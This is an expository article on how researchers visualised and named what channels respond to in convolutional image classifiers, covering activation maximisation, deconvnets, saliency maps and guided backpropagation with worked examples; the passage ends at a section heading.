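# Visualising and naming what channels respond to in deep vision networks, from Simonyan et al. (2014) to Bau et al. (2017)

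## What does it mean to ask what a channel responds to?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that sorts images into categories. Its designers fix its layout, and a training procedure uses photographs that people have labelled to set its weights, the millions of numbers that determine what it computes. Such networks became the standard tool of image recognition after Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. On that year's main benchmark, AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the next best entry. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that there was little insight into how the network achieved this, which they found "deeply unsatisfactory" as science. It was also a practical problem, because without knowing why a network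 works, one can only improve it by trial and error.

Over the next few years, several groups approached the problem by taking a single component of a trained network, most often a channel, and trying to establish what in an image makes it respond. Following one photograph through a network is the easiest way to see what a channel is and why this question is harder than it sounds.

### One photograph, layer by layer

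Zeiler and Fergus use a network closely related to AlexNet. They shrink each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then feed in a crop 224 pixels square. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the input is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

The first layer has 96 filters. Each filter is a small grid of weights, 7 pixels by 7 and three colours deep, for a total of 147. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds up the products. If the left half of a filter has positive weights and the right half negative ones, the sum is large wherever light on the left meets dark on the right. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until the filter has covered the whole image.

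A channel consists of one filter's outputs at every position, and the grid of numbers it produces for a photograph is its activation map. The map keeps the photograph's layout, so a large number at the top left means that the filter's pattern occurs there in the photograph. The first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 channels.

Every number in the maps next passes through the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: relu(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 3 × 3 region of a map, moving two positions at a time. This halves the map's height and width and discards some detail about where the pattern was. After a further step that rescales the channels relative to one another, the first layer outputs 96 maps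 of 55 × 55 numbers.

The second layer's filters run over these 96 maps instead of the pixels, so they respond to combinations of first-layer patterns. The part of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position is its receptive field, which grows with depth. Two stacked layers of 3 × 3 filters cover a 5 × 5 patch, and three cover 7 × 7. Zeiler and Fergus found that their second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

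The fifth layer ends in 256 maps of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers. From here on the layers are fully connected, meaning that each output has a separate weight for every number in the layer below. Such an output has no map. It gives one number per photograph. The last layer has one output for each category the network can name, and its output for category *c* is the class score *S<sub>c</sub>*. A final formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

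$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{S_k}}$$

A class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes become probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%. If the two lower scores each drop by 2, the first class's probability rises to 98% although its own score has not changed. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used scores to study what a class output responds to.

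### Why the weights do not answer the question

People assign each class output a meaning before training. Training adjusts every weight to reduce the mismatch between the network's probabilities and the label a person gave each photograph, so the output assigned to "goose" comes to respond to geese. A channel in a middle layer has no assigned meaning, and training adjusts its weights only to improve the final output.

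In one sense it is still clear what such a channel responds to, because the weights completely specify it as a function from images to maps. But hundreds of millions of multiplications don't help a person who wants to know what the channel is for. The researchers wanted a short description, in the form of a picture, a region or a word, that a person could use to predict when the map will be high. Training doesn't guarantee that a short description exists for any given channel, and much of the later dispute is about how often one does.

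Researchers use "unit" for whichever output they choose to study. Here it means a whole channel in a convolutional layer and a single neuron in a fully connected layer. Researchers study channels partly because there are fewer of them than neurons. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* notes that networks often have millions of neurons, counting each position in each map separately, whereas GoogLeNet has a little over 5,000 channels in nine of its layers. Even 5,000 channels are a lot to inspect by eye.

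### Backpropagation, down to the pixels

Most of the methods use the same calculation, which finds how much an output of the network would change if a number feeding into it changed slightly. This is possible because the network computes a differentiable function of its input. Backpropagation does this for all such numbers at once, starting at the chosen output and working back one layer at a time. Training uses it to find how the error depends on each weight. Simonyan and colleagues held the weights fixed and used it to find how a class score depends on each pixel.

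Each step passes the derivative back by a simple rule. A filter distributes it over its inputs in proportion to its weights. A ReLU passes it through where the input was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Max pooling sends all of it to the position that held the maximum.

For example, suppose an image has three pixels in a row, with values 2, 5 and 1, and a filter has weights −1 and 1. The filter gives −2 + 5 = 3 on the first two pixels and −5 + 1 = −4 on the last two. The ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, pooling keeps the 3, and a final weight of 2 makes the class score 6. Going backwards, the derivative of the score with respect to the pooled value is 2. Pooling passes this 2 to the left position, where the maximum came from, and 0 to the right. The ReLU leaves the 2 unchanged because its input there was positive. The filter multiplies the 2 by −1 and 1, so the derivatives for the three pixels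 are −2, 2 and 0. Raising the middle pixel from 5 to 5.1 confirms its derivative, since the score rises from 6 to 6.2.

The zero for the third pixel holds only for small changes. If that pixel rises from 1 to 9, the filter gives 4 on the right, pooling switches to that side, and the score becomes 8. A real network contains a vast number of these switches, and a derivative describes only small changes around the given image. Simonyan and colleagues stated that they were replacing a highly non-linear function with a linear approximation near one photograph.

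The calculation is attractive because backpropagation needs only one forward and one backward run of the network, whereas changing each of the 150,528 input numbers slightly to see its effect would take a separate run for each.

These methods are post-hoc, which means they examine a network after training, with its weights frozen. Zeiler and Fergus describe the tool they attach to their network as a probe that does no learning, and *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) needs only forward passes, without training or backpropagation. The alternative, building a network whose parts have assigned meanings, changes the thing under study. Post-hoc findings describe only one trained network, and a second training run from different starting weights need not produce the same channels.

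### The photographs and the networks

Two image collections supplied nearly all the training data. One is ImageNet, a set of photographs labelled by the object they show. It is the basis of a yearly competition that, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), had run since 2010 and drawn more than fifty institutions. The competition's classification set has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, some of them very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. The usual measure is top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among the network's five best guesses.

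Places is labelled by scene instead, with categories such as kitchen, living room and coast. *Places* (2016) took its categories from an older data set, SUN, whose makers had collected words that can complete the phrase "I am in a place" and reduced them to about 900 kinds of scene. One subset, Places205, has 2.4 million images in 205 categories. Another, Places365, has 365 categories. Bau and colleagues put it at 1.6 million images, though *Residual-CNDS for Grand Challenge Scene Dataset* (2019) counts 1,803,460 in the standard training set. The labels never name the objects in a scene, so it is surprising when a channel in a network trained on Places responds to lamps.

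Four network designs recur, and Bau and colleagues examined all of them:

- AlexNet (2012) has eight layers with weights, five convolutional and three fully connected, as the textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* sets out, and its first filters are a coarse 11 × 11.
- VGG (2014), by Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, uses small 3 × 3 filters almost throughout, stacks 16 to 19 layers, and widens from 64 channels to 512.
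- GoogLeNet (2014), also called Inception V1, by Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*, has 22 layers, runs filters of several sizes side by side, and needs a twelfth of AlexNet's weights.
- ResNet (2015), by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, reaches 152 layers by adding the input of each small block of layers back to its output; a group of these networks won the 2015 competition with a top-5 error of 3.57%.

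### The model from neuroscience

The practice of describing a component by what excites it is older than these networks. In work published in 1959, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while an electrode recorded from its primary visual cortex, and came across a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey, begins with this experiment and traces the same technique up the visual pathway to cells that respond to faces and to individual celebrities such as Halle Berry.

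Hubel and Wiesel could find only responses to the stimuli they thought to show the cat. Someone who studies an artificial network has a far easier job, because they can record every unit on any number of images and compute the derivatives of its response. Neuroscientists have since borrowed methods from network research. Nguyen and colleagues report that two teams used its image-making methods to produce stimuli for neurons in living macaques, and that some of the pictures resembled monkeys and nurses the animals often met.

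### Three ways of asking

"What does this channel respond to?" turned into three separate questions, each with its own methods.

*Which image would excite this unit most?* Activation maximisation starts from noise or a blank picture and changes the pixels step by step, in the direction that the derivatives indicate, until the unit responds strongly. It does not require a photograph.

One can also ask which pixels of a given photograph excited the channel. The answer is a map laid over that photograph, and it may not hold for other photographs.

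Finding a word that describes what a channel responds to requires people. They can look at the images that activate the channel most strongly and write down what these have in common, or they can label a large set of images in advance so that a program can compare the labelled regions with the channel's activation maps.

Each question leaves something open that another may settle. Suppose a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch, an example from Nguyen and colleagues. The photograph alone cannot show whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. A map of the pixels that drive the response may answer this for that one picture, and a synthesised image might show feathers and no wood. A word for what the unit responds to is the easiest answer to use and check, but it has to come from a vocabulary that someone has chosen. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit tuned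 to something missing from their labelled data will score badly, however consistently it responds.

### The main papers, 2009 to 2017

- 2009: Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduce activation maximisation, on networks trained without labels.
- 2012: Le, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, apply it to a much larger network, also trained without labels.
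- 2013: Zeiler and Fergus project a channel's response to a photograph back to the pixels.
- 2013: Simonyan and colleagues synthesise images for the class outputs of an ImageNet network and compute the first saliency maps for one (later papers often date this work 2014).
- 2014: Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, find object detectors in a network trained only on scene labels.
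- 2015: Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled*, produce unrecognisable images that networks classify with high confidence.
- 2015: Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, blur the image during the search to make the result readable.
- 2015: Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, in *Inceptionism*, excite a whole layer at once and create the DeepDream pictures.
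- 2016: Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images*, penalise abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.
- 2016: Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, make several images for a unit that responds to several kinds of thing.
- 2016: Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Synthesizing the Preferred Inputs for Neurons in Neural Networks via Deep Generator Networks*, search only among pictures that a second, image-making network can produce.
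- 2017: Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, get more varied images from the same approach.
- 2017: Bau and colleagues match channels automatically to more than a thousand labelled concepts.
- 2017: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, in *Feature Visualization*, jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps, and push for several different images per unit.

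## How does gradient ascent produce a unit's preferred image?

A photograph that excites a unit always contains more than the thing that excites it. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, met this problem when they wanted to show what a network's hidden units compute, meaning the units between its input and its output. They could have collected the images with the highest responses, but they saw no good way to decide how many to keep or how to combine them, and often could not tell which part of an image mattered. So they dropped the restriction to existing images and searched for the best possible input:

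$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} h(x)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the unit's response to the image *x*, and arg max means "the image that gives the largest response". The norm ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values. If it were not fixed at a number ρ, the search could often raise the response just by raising the contrast.

Gradient ascent starts from random pixels and changes each one slightly, in proportion to the derivative of the unit's response with respect to that pixel, which backpropagation computes. It then rescales the image to the average norm of the training images and repeats these steps until the response hardly rises. A first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, so its preferred image is its own filter, scaled to that norm, but nobody can work out the preferred image of a deeper unit directly from the weights.

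Erhan and colleagues studied small networks trained without labels on 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12-pixel patches of natural images. Gradient ascent produced pictures that looked like pseudo-digits for some third-layer units and corners for others. They ran the search from nine random starts for each unit, and to their surprise most runs ended at roughly the same picture with nearly the same response. When they showed each picture to the other units, it mostly excited only the unit it was made for. With 20 × 20-pixel patches, however, different starts no longer led to the same picture. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-layer unit as images grew.

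### Which unit stands for faces?

In a network trained without labels, no unit has an assigned meaning. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a nine-layer network on 10 million frames from YouTube videos. To find out whether any of its neurons had become a face detector, they still needed a labelled test set, which had 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. For each neuron, they set 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest response, counted an image as a face when the response passed the threshold, and kept the best accuracy.

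In Le et al. (2012), the best neuron was 81.7% accurate at detecting faces. Answering "no face" every time would score 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple linear filters scored 74%. When they removed the images with faces from the training data and trained again, the best neuron reached only 72.5%. They then searched for the input of norm 1 that most strongly activated the original neuron, and got a picture of a face. The same procedure found neurons for cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%.

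### The class image

Simonyan and colleagues could skip the hunt. Their network had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, so they knew which output stood for which class. For a class *c* they looked for the image

$$I^{*} = \arg\max_{I}\; S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$$

*S<sub>c</sub>*(*I*) is the class score. The second term, the L2 penalty, is a positive number λ times the sum of all squared pixel values. One pixel at 10 adds as much to it as a hundred pixels at 1, so the penalty discourages extreme values. It replaces the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used.

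The search starts from an image of zeros. Simonyan and colleagues trained the network on photographs after subtracting the average training photograph from each, so the image of zeros represents that average. The search changes only the pixels. At the end, they add the average photograph back to the result. They give no value for λ or the step size, so anyone who repeats the experiment has to choose both.

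A score that is just a weighted sum of three pixels shows how the two terms work against each other. Let the weights be *w* = (3, −1, 2), so that *S*(*I*) = 3*I*<sub>1</sub> − *I*<sub>2</sub> + 2*I*<sub>3</sub>. The derivative of the score is *w* wherever the search stands, and the derivative of the penalty is 2λ*I*. The search stops where the two cancel:

$$w - 2\lambda I = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I^{*} = \frac{w}{2\lambda}$$

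With λ = 0.5 the optimum is *w* itself, and its score is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. With λ = 0.1 the optimum is 5*w* = (15, −5, 10), and its score is 70. With no penalty there is no optimum, because the score can grow without limit.

Here are the first steps for λ = 0.5 when each step adds half the derivative to the image:

| Step | Image | Score | Penalty | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
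| 1 | (1.5, −0.5, 1) | 7 | 1.75 | 5.25 |
| 2 | (2.25, −0.75, 1.5) | 10.5 | 3.94 | 6.56 |
| 3 | (2.63, −0.88, 1.75) | 12.25 | 5.36 | 6.89 |
| Limit | (3, −1, 2) | 14 | 7 | 7 |

At step 1 the image is still zero, so the penalty's gradient is also zero and the image moves in the direction of *w*. After that, the penalty cancels more and more of the score's derivative, and each step covers half the remaining distance to the maximum.

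In this example, λ sets only the contrast. The images for λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 have the same pattern, and their scores of 14 and 70 differ only because of λ. In a deep network, the derivative changes whenever a ReLU or a pooling operation switches, so each step of gradient ascent needs a new backpropagation, and a different λ can lead to a different pattern.

### Score or probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the softmax probability, because maximising the probability might make "goose" more probable by removing whatever suggests a swan, without adding any features of a goose. They also tried maximising the probability, and the results were "not visually prominent".

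Later researchers saw the same thing but doubted the explanation. The derivative of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial I} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial I}\right)$$

Simonyan and colleagues blamed the sum inside the brackets, which pushes the other classes' scores down. But the factor *P<sub>c</sub>* in front is also a problem. If 1,000 classes start with about equal scores, *P<sub>c</sub>* is about 0.001, so the derivative shrinks a thousandfold and the search barely moves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, suggest that the softmax may just be harder to optimise, and Nguyen and colleagues tend towards the same view in their survey.

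Maximising the logarithm of the probability can separate the two explanations, because it removes the factor in front of the gradient but keeps the competition between classes. Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well, which would mean that the competing classes were not the main problem. But Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent method and found it no better than maximising the raw probability. In *DAM* (2024), which makes such examples for classifiers of 3D shapes, the logarithm gave the most representative and varied results but a success rate of 61.5%, against 99.7% for the probability. The question is still open, and the class score has remained the usual choice because its pictures look better.

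With that choice, an image that maximises one class score may raise another even higher, so it need not show what distinguishes the class. According to Nguyen and colleagues, an image for the "hartebeest" output is likely to excite "impala" as well, because the two antelopes look alike. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) made images for the "grocery store" output that the network labelled "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second.

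Class scores also have no fixed zero, because adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, even if the number depends on the image. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes a network altered in this way. Its predictions stayed the same, but maps of which pixels matter, computed from the scores, became badly distorted. A preferred image relies on the same derivatives, so the alteration would change it too. Even in an unaltered network, training does not determine the shared number, because the usual training error depends only on differences between scores.

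### What the images showed

Simonyan and colleagues published images for several classes and noted that a single image combined different aspects of a class's appearance. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune describe the typical result as several ostrich heads without bodies, in unnatural colours. They attribute the repetition to the search, in which the derivative at every step both strengthens an existing ostrich head and starts new ones elsewhere, since either change raises the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, add that images made with an L2 penalty are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour at "strategic locations".

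The L2 penalty does little to prevent unnatural arrangements of pixels. Shuffling an image's pixels leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so a photograph and its scrambled copy get the same penalty. Later researchers added stronger regularisers that also penalise these arrangements.

People can learn something new from even a crude picture. The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) includes images for the class "llama" that contain the diamond-shaped mesh of metal fences. Photographs of llamas often show such fences, and the network had evidently learned to use them as a sign of the animal.

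### What one optimum leaves out

Gradient ascent climbs to a peak near its starting point, and there may be a higher one elsewhere. Suppose a unit's response is the larger of two weighted sums, as max pooling would produce, with weights (3, −1, 2) and (−1, 3, 1), and let λ be 0.5 again. A search that starts at (1, 0, 0) ends at (3, −1, 2), where the response is 14. A search that starts at (0, 1, 0) ends at (−1, 3, 1), where the response is 11, and no small step from there increases the objective. Either picture alone would be misleading because the unit responds strongly to both.

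A single class output can respond to very different images, as the "grocery store" output must for rows of produce and a shop front seen from the car park. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune sorted each class's training photographs into ten groups of similar images. For each group, they started a search from the average of the 15 photographs nearest its centre. For "bell pepper", the searches produced separate pictures of a single red pepper, several red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. A search that starts from noise tends to mix such variants in one image, which probably explains much of what Simonyan and colleagues saw.

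The grocery-store result shows that other peaks can exist, which also weakens the early evidence for a single peak. Erhan and colleagues found that searches from different noise images often end at similar pictures, but noise images may be too alike to lead anywhere else. When runs do differ, the highest response is a poor way to choose among them. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes the same kind of search on a network that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known for responding to faces, the run with the highest response did not give the clearest face. The paper recommends picking by eye, though a person who expects a face will tend to pick the picture that has one.

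The preferred image also doesn't show a unit's invariances, the changes to an image that leave the response alone. In the three-pixel example, adding (1, 3, 0) to any image leaves the score unchanged, because 3 × 1 − 1 × 3 = 0. So (4, 2, 2) scores 14, the same as the optimum (3, −1, 2), although its middle pixel is bright where the optimum's is dark. The optimum is just the image with the smallest norm among all those that score 14. Zeiler and Fergus made this objection to the method in general. They mentioned a remedy that uses second derivatives, which measure how fast the response falls in each direction away from the peak, but doubted that it would work for higher layers, where the invariances are too complicated for a simple local description.

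The optimal image also tells a reader little about how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues note that optimisation generally yields one extreme example, whereas a data set also shows what excites a unit weakly and moderately. The face neuron that Le and colleagues found misclassified 18.3% of the test images even at its best threshold, but its optimal image looks like a face, and a reader who saw only that image might think the neuron detects faces reliably. Le and colleagues could measure the error rate only with labelled photographs.

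## How is a response to a photograph traced back to its pixels?

Looking at the photographs that excite a channel most is not enough to tell which pixels caused the response. In 2013, two groups published ways to project a response back onto the pixels of the photograph that produced it. Zeiler and Fergus did this for channels in the middle layers, and Simonyan and colleagues did it for class scores.

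### Running the network backwards

Zeiler and Fergus attach a second network to the one they study, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet. It uses the same filters and pooling regions, but it runs from channels down to pixels. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run a photograph forward through the network. For each pooling region, record which position held the maximum. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
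2. Pick one number in one channel's activation map and set every other number in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the region with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero. Activation maps are never negative after a ReLU, so Zeiler and Fergus require the same of their reconstructions.
5. Filter: apply flipped copies of the layer's own filters. This spreads each value over the patch it came from, in proportion to the filter's weights.
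6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

In the three-pixel network from the first section, the pixel values 2, 5 and 1 gave 3 and 0 after the ReLU. Pooling kept the 3, so the switch records "left". On the way back, unpooling gives (3, 0), and rectifying changes nothing. The filter's weights, −1 and 1, then spread the 3 over the first two pixels as −3 and 3, so the result is (−3, 3, 0). This shows the step from dark to light that the filter detected, with 0 for the third pixel because it did not contribute to the 3.

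The switches come from one photograph, so the reconstruction looks like a piece of that photograph, with the parts that contributed most standing out.

### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5, found each channel's nine strongest responses among ImageNet's validation photographs, and projected each response back to pixels separately. They printed the projections beside the matching patches of the photographs. The patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it responded to grass in the background, so naming it after the objects in the foreground would have been wrong.

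Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters were very fine or very coarse patterns, with little in between, and the second-layer projections contained false patterns caused by sampling the image too sparsely. They therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and the stride, the distance a filter moves between positions, from 4 pixels to 2. The new network's top-5 validation error was 16.5%, compared with 18.1% for their own copy of AlexNet. These changes may not explain the whole gain, because the new network also connected middle-layer channels that AlexNet had kept apart to fit on two graphics processors.

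To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the response of the strongest fifth-layer channel at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the projection showed the dog's face, and the channel's activity fell when the square covered the face. This is good evidence because the test uses only forward runs, so it does not depend on the deconvnet's rules. But they published only three such examples, and the grass channel is not among them. Zhou and colleagues later adapted the test to measure receptive fields.

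In the same experiment, covering the Pomeranian's face but leaving a ball visible changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". The strongest channel did not always respond to the part of the image that most affected the class. In a photograph of a car, it responded to lettering, while the class probability depended most on a wheel. In the third photograph, it responded to faces, while the class depended on a dog.

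In another experiment, Zeiler and Fergus masked the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five frontal pictures of dogs and noted which outputs of a layer rose and which fell. They then measured how often the direction of change differed between two dogs. In layer 5, this disagreement was 0.067 to 0.079 for the parts of the face and 0.107 for random patches, so masking an eye had a fairly similar effect from one dog to the next. In layer 7, the gap between face parts and random patches almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). They suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between breeds.

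### The gradient as a map

The class images that Simonyan and colleagues made by gradient ascent describe a class in general. To explain the score of one photograph *I*<sub>0</sub>, they start from a score that is a plain weighted sum of pixels, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but the first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one near *I*<sub>0</sub>:

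$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here *w* is the list of derivatives that backpropagation computes, and *b* is a constant. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour, and the saliency map keeps the largest magnitude:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} |w_{ijk}|$$

A pixel with derivatives of 0.1, −0.7 and 0.3 gets the value 0.7, the largest of their absolute values. In the three-pixel network, the derivatives −2, 2 and 0 become 2, 2 and 0. A high value marks a pixel where a small change would alter the score a lot, but the map doesn't show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score.

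Simonyan and colleagues tested the maps in the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet competition, where a program has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. A map may mark only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used colour to find the rest. They took the colours of the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and those of the least salient 30% as a sample of the background. A standard segmentation program then used these samples to separate the object from the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object.

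Simonyan et al. (2014) had a localisation error of 46.4%. The winning method, which was trained on labelled boxes, had an error of 29.9%. Simonyan et al.'s own entry from the year before, also trained on boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. A network trained only on class labels therefore carries information about where objects are, although the segmentation program contributed to the result. Finding the main object is also easier than finding the pixels that support one class over another, and a photograph with only one prominent object can't show which of the two the method has done.

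### Three rules for the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues then compared their gradient with the deconvnet one type of layer at a time. At a convolutional layer, backpropagation passes the derivative through the flipped filter, as the deconvnet does. At a pooling layer, it sends the derivative to the position of the maximum, which the switch records. The two methods differ only at the ReLU. Let *X* be the ReLU's input on the forward run and *R* the signal that arrives from above on the backward run. **1**(…) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

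$$\text{gradient: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(X>0) \qquad \text{deconvnet: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(R>0)$$

At each ReLU, the gradient method blocks the backward signal wherever the ReLU was off during the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks the backward signal wherever it is negative, regardless of the forward pass.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two conditions. They had built networks without any pooling layers, so the deconvnet had no switches to use, and its projections from the higher layers showed no recognisable structure. They reasoned that a low-layer unit responds to one pattern, which the filters alone can reproduce, while a higher unit responds to many, so the method needs information from a particular photograph. The record of which ReLUs were on supplies that information. Their method, guided backpropagation, passes a signal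 only where both numbers are positive:

$$\text{guided backpropagation: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(X>0)\cdot\mathbf{1}(R>0)$$

The table applies the three rules to the same three positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input *X* | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal *R* | −1 | 4 | 5 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 |

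At position 1, the ReLU was on, and raising its input would lower the response under study. The gradient keeps this −1, and the other two rules drop it. At position 2, the ReLU was off, so a small change to its input would have no effect. The deconvnet still passes the 4 down, so it may highlight pixels that contributed nothing. Only the gradient measures how the response would change. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like the deconvnet, does not compute a true gradient. They drop the negative signals on purpose because these come from neurons that reduce the response they want to show.

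To compare the two methods fairly, they replaced the strides in the trained network with max pooling, which provided the switches that the deconvnet uses. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures on a network that had max pooling from the start. They judged the methods by how the pictures looked, and a sharp picture need not be a good explanation of the network's response.

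### Does the map depend on the unit?

A projection depends on the unit where the backward pass starts and on the pooling switches and ReLU states recorded in the forward pass. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, asked how much each contributes. Researchers usually choose photographs that excite the unit, so a projection will look relevant to the unit even if it is only a processed copy of the photograph.

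Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph through AlexNet, kept its max-pooling switches and ReLU states, and then ran the signal backward from three starting points: the most active neuron, a randomly chosen neuron, and a random mixture of all neurons. The resulting pictures hardly differed, especially those from the deeper layers, whether the method was the deconvnet, the plain gradient or a hybrid that works much like guided backpropagation. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that such pictures describe deep neurons poorly. Activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from noise rather than a photograph.

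Their result raises the possibility that the grass in the grass channel's projections came partly from the switches. Zeiler and Fergus could have checked this by covering the grass in those nine photographs and seeing whether the channel stopped responding.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained where the sharp pictures come from. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights, which has learned nothing. Take one small patch *y* of the image. Each filter *w* whose ReLU is on at that patch adds a copy of itself to the map, multiplied by the backward signal *v* that reaches it. For the plain gradient, *v* is positive as often as negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive *v*. Every filter that remains also has a positive product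 with *y*, so it points within 90 degrees of *y*, and the average of many such filters points along *y* itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v,0)]\cdot\mathbb{E}[w\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot y>0)] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over random weights, and *c* is their standard deviation. If *v* keeps its sign, the first factor is zero. With enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the photograph, whichever class is chosen. The deconvnet gives noise in this small network because it ignores which ReLUs were on. Adding max pooling restores that information, because the largest value in a region nearly always comes from a position where the ReLU was on. The deconvnet then reproduces the photograph too.

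The averaging works only if filters are small. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters reproduced a picture of a cat better than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons, which processed the whole image at once.

In a trained network the copy is incomplete, because the filters are no longer random. Those in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery. They tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer network, by computing maps for two randomly chosen class outputs on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. They also altered a photograph of a panda almost invisibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map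 changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who found that the plain gradient barely depended on the chosen unit either. Both findings may be correct, because two noisy maps can cover the same object and still differ at nearly every pixel. A pixel-by-pixel distance measures this difference, but a person sees the same fuzzy patch in both maps. If this explains the disagreement, the gradient does depend on the class, but in a way that is hard for a person to use.

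### Randomising the weights

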